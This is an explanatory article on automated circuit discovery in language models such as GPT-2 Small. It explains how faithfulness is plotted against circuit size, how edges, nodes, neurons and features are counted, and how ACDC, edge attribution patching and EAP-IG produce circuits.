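# Faithfulness against circuit size in automated circuit discovery

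## Circuits, edges and the faithfulness score

Automated circuit discovery is a set of techniques for finding the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks by examining and altering their internal parts. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and an algorithm searches the network for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that can still produce the behaviour with all the others disabled.

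Small circuits are easier to study, but they usually reproduce less of the behaviour. Papers in this area therefore plot faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that a circuit recovers, against circuit size. Reading such a plot requires knowing what counts as a connection and what happens to the connections outside the circuit.

Most of the examples come from GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With 117 million parameters it is tiny by current standards, but circuit researchers have studied it more than any other model.

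### The model as a graph

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

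These parts pass information to each other by addition, and that is what makes it possible to cut single connections. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the model in terms of a "residual stream": a vector at each token position that starts out as the token's embedding, and to which every head and every MLP adds its own output. So the input to any part is a plain sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier parts. The MLP in the third layer, for instance, receives a sum of 39 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 36 heads and the outputs of two MLPs. (The model rescales the sum before using it, so the terms do interact a little, but the sum itself is exact.)

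Because this input is a sum, a researcher can change one head's term and leave the other 38 alone, while every other part of the model still receives that head's original output. The computational graph represents the model in these terms. Its nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs, the input and the output, and each edge stands for one node's term in another node's input. Edges can skip layers. All layers add to the same vector, so the code contains no separate connection from layer 1 to layer 9, but the arithmetic is the same as if there were one.

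Li and Janson (2024) explain the usual count of 32,491 edges in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A head uses its input to compute a query and a key, which together determine which positions it attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. A researcher can alter the input to each of the three separately, so every earlier node has three edges to a head and only one to an MLP or to the output.

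| Edges | Count |
|---|---|
| Head to head in a later layer (66 pairs of layers × 12 × 12 heads × 3) | 28,512 |
| Between a head and the input or an MLP | 3,744 |
| Among the input and the MLPs | 78 |
| From any node to the output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

Nearly nine tenths of the edges run from one head to another, and their number grows roughly with the square of the depth. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) unrolls speech models in the same way and finds the same quadratic growth. The count also depends on how finely one draws the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node, so GPT-2 Small has about 590,000 edges on a typical prompt. Other researchers count whole nodes, single neurons or learned features instead of edges.

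### Two tasks and their corrupted prompts

A circuit is always defined for a particular task, which in this literature consists of pairs of prompts and a score. In each pair, the clean prompt elicits the behaviour being studied. The corrupted prompt is as similar as possible to the clean one, but either doesn't elicit the behaviour or calls for a different answer.

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A clean prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of that size makes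 the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) creates the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

The other running example is the Greater-Than task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model gets the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must supply the last two digits of the end year, which are valid if they are 33 or higher. The score, called the probability difference, is the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averages 0.817. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so the model puts probability on end years that are valid for 1701 but invalid for 1732.

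The two prompts differ so little partly because the values inside the model at a given position depend on the token there and on its neighbours. Li and Janson point out that swapping in values from a very differently worded sentence would feed the model contradictory information. The choice of replacement also determines which behaviour the circuit explains. With "Sally", the sentence still calls for a name, and Mary and John are still the two people at the store. An edge that carries only this shared information has nearly the same value on both prompts, so cutting it has almost no effect and a search will tend to leave it out. An IOI circuit therefore accounts for the choice between the two names, but need not account for why the model produces a name at all.

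### Running a circuit

Suppose someone proposes 300 edges as the IOI circuit. To test them, a researcher first runs the whole model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every node. Then the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, from input to output, but assembles the input of each node $v$ term by term:

$$\text{input to } v \;=\; \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

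The sum goes over all edges that lead into $v$. The switch $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its stored output from the corrupted run. Edges outside the circuit therefore carry corrupted values instead of current ones. Researchers call this replacement ablation. The replacement values here are usually corrupted activations, though some papers use zeros or averages.

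The value $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in this run, not in an ordinary clean run, and most of the input to $u$ may already be corrupted. If the circuit keeps the edge from head A to MLP B but none of the edges into A, then A computes its output from corrupted inputs alone, and the edge from A to B delivers the same value as if the researcher had cut it. A kept edge has an effect only as part of an unbroken chain that starts at the input, which is why Hanna and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, delete such stranded edges before they score a circuit. An edge circuit is also a more precise claim than a list of important heads, because a single node can send its current output along one edge and its corrupted output along another.

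The formula gives the full model's output on the clean prompt when every switch is 1, and its output on the corrupted prompt when every switch is 0, because the output node then receives only stored values.

This test is hard for a small circuit, because almost all of the model is running on corrupted input that favours the wrong answer. The Greater-Than circuit that Hanna and colleagues assembled by hand in 2023 still reached a probability difference of 72.7%, against 81.7% for the full model. When they instead gave the circuit corrupted input and the rest of the model clean input, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

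### From a raw score to faithfulness

One could stop there and divide: 72.7 over 81.7 is about 89%. Wang and colleagues did much the same for IOI. Their circuit fell short of the full model's logit difference by 0.46, and they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. (They measured faithfulness itself as that shortfall, so in their paper a smaller number is better.)

The trouble with a plain ratio is that zero on the raw scale has no special standing. Take some invented logit differences. The full model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, perhaps because one name happens to be slightly more likely in either case. A circuit with no edges at all would then get credit for 0.5/3.5, or 14% of the behaviour. Normalised faithfulness removes this credit by measuring from the empty circuit:

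$$\text{faithfulness} \;=\; \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the task score, averaged over many prompts. If the circuit in the example scores 2.9, its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4/3.0 = 0.80. The empty circuit now gets 0 and the full model gets 1, whatever the task, so one can put IOI and Greater-Than on the same axis. The scale does not stop at those two values. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 would score −0.1, and one with 3.8 would score 1.1.

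The faithfulness score still depends on a floor set by the corrupted prompts. If these prompts swapped the two names, making "John" the right answer, the empty circuit would score around −3.5, and the same raw 2.9 would give a faithfulness of 6.4/7.0, or 0.91. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same formula and, for this sort of reason, fixes the pairing of clean and corrupted prompts in advance.

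### KL divergence, the other vertical axis

Some papers put a different quantity on the vertical axis. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced the ACDC algorithm, compare the circuit's whole output with the model's by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \;=\; \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

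Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $t$ on a clean prompt, $Q(t)$ is the probability that the circuit gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lower is better, so a plot of KL divergence against circuit size goes down where a faithfulness plot goes up.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can disagree. On an IOI prompt, the full model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, while a circuit gives them 7% and 0.2%. The ratio is 35 to 1 both times, so the logit difference is the same and the faithfulness is a perfect 1. Yet the circuit has moved more than 40 percentage points of probability onto other words, and the KL divergence is at least 0.67 (using natural logarithms). The circuit has lost whatever raises both names together. Logit difference cancels out that effect,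 and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it for this reason, because parts that promote names in general don't explain how the model chooses between Mary and John.

KL divergence has the opposite limitation. A value of 0.3 could mean that the circuit predicts John instead of Mary, or that it gets the names right but gives slightly too much probability to "the". It also has no sign, so a circuit that does the task better than the full model can get the same score as one that does it worse.

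Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, while *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) suggests computing several and trusting logit difference most when they conflict. The two recommendations suit different tasks. ACDC needs a quantity to minimise at every step, on any task, and logit difference is awkward for this because it can overshoot its target. In one early run on IOI, the shrinking circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, when the target was about 3.55. Logit difference is better suited to judging a finished IOI circuit, because it directly measures the behaviour in question, the choice between the two names. A third option, the probability of the right answer, can give different results from both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)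 tested how GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, recalls facts, and found that probability put more weight than logit difference on one token position.

### The faithfulness curve

Each faithfulness curve covers one discovery method, one model and one task. The researcher uses the method to find circuits at a series of sizes, runs each one as described, computes its faithfulness and joins the points with a line. Hanna and colleagues (2024) used circuits of 30, 40 and so on up to 100 edges, then every hundred up to 1,000, and went on to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. Mueller and colleagues used ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, with half at 2% or below because the small circuits are the interesting ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still plots unfaithfulness against the number of edges for GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than.

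A curve that runs all the way to the full set of edges ends at exactly 1, because a circuit with every edge is the whole model. A random ranking of edges would also reach 1, so this end point can't be used to judge a method. A curve that stops at 1,000 or 2,000 edges covers only a few per cent of GPT-2 Small, and its last point can be well below 1. On a task about naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), one of the methods that Hanna and colleagues tested in 2024 was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges. At the left end of the curve, a circuit with no edges scores exactly 0, and one with a few dozen edges often scores close to 0, since it may not yet contain a working chain from input to output.

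Between these two ends, the score mostly rises as edges are added, but it can also fall. Li and Janson note that adding edges to a circuit can make its output worse under every kind of ablation they consider. In IOI, for example, Wang and colleagues found two heads, which they named Negative Name Movers, that reliably lower the logit of the correct name. Adding the edges from these heads to the output lowers the score, even though the heads are as much a part of how GPT-2 Small does the task as the helpful ones. A circuit without them can score above 1. Edges also depend on each other. A new edge may bring correct information into a node whose other inputs are still corrupted, and this mixture can be worse than having every input corrupted.

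A single point on the curve is hard to interpret. Choosing by faithfulness alone would always lead to the full model, and choosing by size alone would lead to the empty circuit, so any circuit reflects a decision about how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller size. That decision is often just a threshold in the code, but it can affect which method looks better. On a task about gendered pronouns, Hanna and colleagues compared two fast gradient-based methods with the slower method of ablating each edge in turn. The fast methods did worse at 500 edges and below, and the gap closed after that. Even with correct measurements, a paper that tested only 300-edge circuits would have ranked the methods differently from one that tested only 800-edge circuits.

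## What counts as circuit size

A circuit's size depends on how researchers divide the model into parts. Conmy and colleagues treat this division as a choice researchers make before any search starts. When faithfulness is plotted against size, the choice changes the total on the horizontal axis and can also change the shape of the curve, even for the same model and task.

### The same number of edges in different graphs

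GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, and 11,611 if each head has a single input. Edges between heads make up 28,512 of the first total and 9,504 of the second. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) follows Conmy and colleagues in drawing each head as four nodes, three that receive the query, key and value inputs and one that sends the output. The 32,491 edges between different components stay the same, but also counting the three links inside each head adds 432, for a total of 32,923.

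The number of nodes alone doesn't show which graph a paper uses. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a graph with 156 nodes and 32,491 edges, so it counts each head as a single node but splits the edges that enter it.

Many papers report sparsity, the percentage of edges removed, which doesn't show how many edges the model has. Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.88 million edges, and found circuits with 0.04% of them, or about 1,550 edges. The same percentage of GPT-2 Small's edges would be 13.

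| Graph | Total edges | 1,000 edges as a share | Edges left at 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, one input per head | 11,611 | 8.6% | 232 |
| GPT-2 Small, three inputs per head | 32,491 | 3.1% | 650 |
| GPT-2 Small, separate token positions (IOI) | about 593,000 | 0.17% | about 11,900 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 0.03% | about 77,600 |

No constant factor converts between edge counts in the first two rows. Suppose a circuit needs head A's output only to compute head B's key. This takes one edge in either graph. In the finer graph, B's query and value still receive A's corrupted output, but in the coarser graph the edge restores A's output to B's query, key and value. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges of the finer graph. Merging them would leave between 23 and 68 edges in the coarser graph, depending on how many share both a source and a destination head, and the merged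 circuit could have a different faithfulness.

### Whole nodes and the weighted edge count

Some discovery methods rank whole nodes instead of edges. To put a circuit of 20 heads on the same axis as one of 300 edges, a researcher needs an exchange rate. Mueller and colleagues set one for MIB: including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, and including only part of a node counts as that fraction of them. They measure the fraction in "neurons", by which they mean the coordinates of the node's output vector (768 in GPT-2 Small). The size of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is then its weighted edge count:

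$$|\mathcal{C}| \;=\; \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the circuit's edges, $N_u$ is the set of neurons in the node $u$ where an edge starts, and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. In an ordinary edge circuit every fraction is 1, so the formula counts edges. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the model gives the share plotted on the axis.

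A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 396 edges to the inputs of the 132 heads in later layers, 12 to the MLPs and one to the output, so the whole head counts as 409 edges. If a circuit keeps only 60 of the head's 768 coordinates, the head counts as 409 × 60/768, or about 32 edges.

| Part of GPT-2 Small in the circuit | Weighted edges | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A single edge | 1 | 0.003% |
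| Whole head in layer 12 | 2 | 0.006% |
| Whole head in layer 11 | 39 | 0.12% |
| 60 of the 768 coordinates of a head in layer 1 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Whole head in layer 1 | 409 | 1.3% |
| Whole input node | 445 | 1.4% |

The smallest circuits in MIB are limited to 0.1% of the model's edges, which is 32 edges in GPT-2 Small. Including any whole node outside the last layer adds more edges than that. A circuit also needs a path from the input to the output, and the input node alone accounts for 1.4% of the edges. An edge circuit can form such a path with two edges, one from the input to a head and one from the head to the output. Node circuits therefore can't be as sparse as edge circuits, however well a method ranks the nodes. Mueller and colleagues found that using whole nodes would produce empty circuits at several of the small sizes, so they ran the node methods on individual neurons. The node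 methods still did much worse than the edge methods, which they think is likely because every node adds so many edges.

This conversion rate is sensible, but it is a convention. A head in the first layer adds about 200 times as much to circuit size as one in the last layer, only because more of the model comes after it. 768 coordinates scattered over the whole model can add about as much as one complete head, although a person would find them much harder to study.

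The count at least matches the circuit that MIB runs, whereas in some other work the two differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Separate edges for each token position

An ordinary edge is in the circuit at every token position or at none. The Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens, so an edge that matters only at the last two digits of the start year has to be kept at all 12. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* removes this restriction by giving each edge a separate copy at each position. GPT-2 Small then has 389,892 edges for Greater-Than, and new edges between positions inside each attention head bring the total to about 424,000. For Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, the graph for an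 IOI prompt has nearly 26 million edges.

Position also affects which edges a method selects. The paper builds on edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. The usual version adds up an edge's scores over all positions, which can misrank edges. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores cancel and the edge looks useless. An edge with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

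One test of how often scores cancel ranked GPT-2 Small's edges for IOI twice, once adding the scores over positions with their signs and once adding their absolute values. The two top 1% lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, while rankings that used the same procedure on different subsets of the data differed in 3.9%. In a similar test for the second problem, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. So position-agnostic circuits can miss important edges as well as include unnecessary copies.

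On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. On IOI and a gender-bias task, they also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. Faithfulness here mostly means the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's.

Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted. On the shared axis, an ordinary Greater-Than edge counts 12 times, once per token. If each edge of an ordinary circuit mattered at just one position, dropping the other copies would make the circuit 12 times smaller without any better choice of edges. Savings beyond a factor of 12 require different edges. Dropping the copies is still useful, because a circuit that specifies where each edge matters is a more precise claim about the model.

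Prompts also differ in length, so position 7 may hold a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. The authors therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and look for edges between spans. A span can cover one token in one prompt and three in another, so the same circuit has a different number of edges on each prompt, and the sizes on these curves are averages. The authors also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the labels. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed labels, provided it was given the tokens that mattered most to the model under study.

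### Neurons and learned features

Heads and MLPs are large components that often do several things at once, so a researcher may know that a head belongs to a circuit and still have little idea what it contributes. This is the main reason researchers build circuits from smaller units. When they plot faithfulness against size for these circuits, they usually measure size in nodes instead of edges.

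Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) drew an early and influential pair of such curves in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, one for neurons and one for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. The paper tested Pythia-70M, a small open research model, on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

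The comparison somewhat favors the features. An SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly, and in this study the SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues let the circuit include this remainder as an "error node", which counts as one node although it is a whole vector. They note that such a node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, so they also plotted curves without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream badly damaged the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness of the feature circuits. Removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less harm. The result also varied by sentence type. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the 86-node circuit that they studied by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

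Later work suggests that much of the gap between features and neurons came from the choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, use "neuron" for any coordinate of an internal vector. But an MLP also has a wider inner layer, where a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately before the MLP combines them into its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of these inner neurons with circuits made of MLP output coordinates, using the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others. The circuits made of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller. The factor was also about 100 in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

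As an explanation, Arora and colleagues suggest that the network tends to line up meaningful quantities with single inner neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons separately. This reason does not apply to the output coordinates.

A different scoring method, relevance patching, closed the rest of the gap. It takes gradients through a version of the model whose nonlinear parts are replaced by linear ones. *RelP* (2025) had already found that this improved the faithfulness of neuron circuits on Pythia-70M. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 inner neurons chosen this way were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, about as few as with SAE features. Circuit size therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the unit.

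These 200 neurons aren't directly comparable to 200 edges of GPT-2 Small. The nodes here are only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running but aren't counted. When Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. The circuit is therefore very small if measured in neurons, but it has several times as many edges as the whole edge graph of GPT-2 Small.

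Giving sizes as percentages doesn't help much either. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports two circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B that each keep 70% of the units. One keeps 371 of 528 nodes and the other keeps 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons. With everything else set to zero, the node circuit recovered 0.35 of the behaviour and the neuron circuit 0.24.

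The newest curves use features from cross-layer transcoders, which are trained replacements for a model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compares several ways of choosing which features to keep, with budgets from 50 to 800 features. The table gives mean faithfulness on IOI for three of them: an adapted version of relevance patching, a method based on ordinary gradients, and an extension of the gradient method that also favours features that work well together.

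| Model and method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, relevance patching | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gradients | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gradients with interactions | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, relevance patching | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gradients | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gradients with interactions | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

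The differences between methods shrink as the budget grows, and Chen and colleagues report that the gradient and patching methods converge at budgets of 400 and 800 features. Budgets that large cover most of the features that matter, so the ranking near the cutoff makes little difference. Chen and colleagues concentrate on budgets up to 200 because they think people struggle to understand circuits of 400 features or more. This seems a good reason to care about small budgets, although the advantages there are modest. On Gemma-2-2B, faithfulness at 50 features had a standard deviation of about 0.4 or more for every method in the table, so a difference of 0.05 between two means is small compared with the spread.

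These budgets also measure something different from the size of an ACDC circuit. Chen and colleagues count a feature twice if it appears at two token positions. They choose the features separately for each prompt, so they may have to interpret many more than 200 distinct features across all prompts. ACDC's circuit for Greater-Than, by contrast, has the same 68 edges on every prompt.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

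Even with an agreed unit, a faithfulness plot looks different on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. MIB's circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on) are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, where the range from 0.1% to 2% takes up 43% of the width. On a linear axis, all the circuits up to 2% fit into 2% of the width, while half of it goes to circuits between 50% and 100%, a range where nobody looks for an interpretable circuit. MIB's two area scores nevertheless use the linear scale.

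A linear axis hides the early rise in faithfulness, which is usually the part of interest, but a logarithmic axis makes size increases among large circuits look small. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a conventionally trained model with GPT-2 Small's graph first reached 90% faithfulness on IOI at 4,000 edges and 95% at 16,000. On a logarithmic axis, this increase takes up the same width as an increase from 25 edges to 100. On a linear axis, it spans more than a third of the model's edges. A logarithmic axis also can't show the empty circuit, the one point where faithfulness is 0 by definition.

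The slope also changes meaning, from the gain per added edge on a linear axis to the gain per doubling on a logarithmic one. For example, a method might start at a faithfulness of 0 with 32 edges and gain 0.1 with every doubling, reaching 1 after ten doublings, at about 32,800 edges. On a logarithmic axis its curve is a straight line. On a linear axis the curve rises steeply and then flattens, with half of the gain in the first 3% of the width. The gain per added edge halves whenever the circuit doubles in size. The straight line hides this steady decline, and the linear plot can make it look as though the returns suddenly drop at some particular size.

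On a logarithmic axis, some changes of unit shift the curve without changing its shape. Counting every edge 12 times because the prompt has 12 tokens does this, and so does replacing edge counts with percentages. But going from edges to whole nodes, or from MLP outputs to inner neurons, changes which circuits are possible at each size, and no choice of axis can correct for that.

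## How each discovery method produces a series of circuits

Drawing a faithfulness curve requires circuits of many sizes, which the discovery methods produce in different ways. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those it can't remove without damage. Edge attribution patching and related methods score every edge with gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Bayat Makou and colleagues still grouped the methods this way in 2026. The choice of method determines how much compute each extra point on the curve requires and whether neighbouring points are versions of the same circuit.

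### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates what researchers used to do by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, reaching each node only after all the nodes that read from it. At each node it tries the incoming edges in turn. It cuts one edge $e$ from the current graph $H$, runs what is left on all the prompts, and compares the output with that of the full model $G$. The edge stays out if

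$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) \;<\; \tau$$

and goes back in otherwise. Edges that ACDC removed earlier carry their corrupted values throughout.

ACDC's test compares each graph with the one just before it, so the threshold $\tau$ limits how much a single removal can increase the divergence but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.005$, ACDC would accept 1,000 removals that each add 0.001, and the finished circuit would have a divergence of 1.

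The threshold is also the only control over the size of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model with 1,377 edges that completes variable names in Python documentation. A threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges, with a divergence of 1.2, and a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, with a divergence of 0.33. Nobody can know the size before the run, so someone who wanted a 100-edge circuit would have to guess a threshold between these two, run ACDC again and count the edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of exactly equal size, which required an extra extraction step that differed for each method.

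Each point on an ACDC curve requires a complete run. A run passes through every size between the full model and the final circuit, but the intermediate graphs make poor points because they are pruned unevenly. Halfway through a run, ACDC has pruned the later layers and hasn't touched the earlier ones.

A run takes about one forward pass over the prompts for every edge. For IOI, with 50 prompts and the coarser graph of GPT-2 Small that has one input per head, this took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. One likely reason is that a program can skip testing the edges into a node with no outgoing edges left, since that node can't affect the output, and a low threshold produces fewer such nodes. Conmy and colleagues didn't expect these big circuits to matter much for circuit discovery, but the circuits made up most of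 the points on the frontiers of their curves. *PAHQ* (2025) runs the same number of tests but reduces the compute each one takes by keeping high numerical precision only for the component under test and running the rest of the network at low precision.

The order of the tests can also change the result. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which two heads feed an OR gate, so either head is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other can produce the output alone, and then has to keep the second. In most of their experiments, they tested the heads of a layer from the highest number to the lowest, but on one task, in a two-layer model, they found that going from the lowest to the highest was important for good results. This dependence on order is a concern because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

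### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), treats the model as if it were linear near the clean prompt. Let $L$ be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. Cutting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes one term in the input of $v$ from $z_u$ to $z'_u$, and the estimated effect is this change multiplied by the slope of the loss:

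$$\text{score}(u,v) \;=\; (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

Here $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. A positive score means the loss would rise without the edge, so the edge helps with the task.

The method needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt to get $z'_u$, one on the clean prompt to get $z_u$, and one backward pass to get the gradients. A single backward pass is enough because the input of $v$ is a sum. A small change in one term has the same effect as an equal change in any other, so all the edges into $v$ share one gradient. GPT-2 Small has 445 node inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the output), and their gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

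After averaging the scores over many prompt pairs, a researcher sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Syed and colleagues report results for every $k$. The same ranking serves for all of them, so adding a point to the curve only requires running the new circuit on the prompts, though this can be slow. For the models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters in Hanna and colleagues' 2024 paper, measuring faithfulness took longer than any other step, including scoring the edges.

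One can also build the ranking by cutting each edge of the full model in turn and measuring the exact effect. This takes about as many forward passes as one ACDC run but gives a ranking that covers every circuit size. It is still too slow for most purposes. Syed and colleagues tried it only on the small Python model because GPT-2 Small would have taken too long.

In their comparison on the small model, the estimated scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the measured effects were on average about half as large as the estimates. For the worst outliers, which were edges from the input embeddings, the effect levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value, while the linear estimate kept growing. *RelP* and several other methods try to correct such errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026),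 which uses the known errors of some estimates to improve others, points out that even accurate scores for single edges wouldn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because running a circuit cuts thousands of edges at once.

The OR gate is the clearest example of this problem. Cutting either head while the other is intact changes nothing, so both score zero and rank last. ACDC keeps one of them. On the toy model, an older gradient method that Conmy and colleagues tested found neither.

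### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP measures the slope only at the clean prompt, where it can be zero even if the edge matters. Suppose an edge carries a single number $x$ and the loss is $-\min(x, 1)$. On the clean prompt $x$ is 3 and on the corrupted prompt it is 0, so cutting the edge raises the loss by 1, from −1 to 0. But the loss is flat at $x = 3$, so EAP multiplies the change of −3 by a slope of 0 and gives the edge a score of 0.

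With KL divergence as the loss, EAP cannot rank the edges. The full model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, so all the gradients at the clean prompt are zero, and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task scores such as the logit difference.

EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The name refers to integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which parts of an input a network responds to. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score is

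$$\text{score}(u,v) \;=\; (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

For each $k$, the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings. No real text has these blended embeddings, but the network can still process them. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula is the same as EAP's.

In the example with the flat loss, suppose the number on the edge moves evenly from 0 to 3 along the path. With five steps, the method takes the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is −1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is −3 × −0.2 = 0.6. This is still below the real effect of 1, but the edge no longer scores zero. KL divergence also works as a loss now, since its gradient is not zero on the blended prompts.

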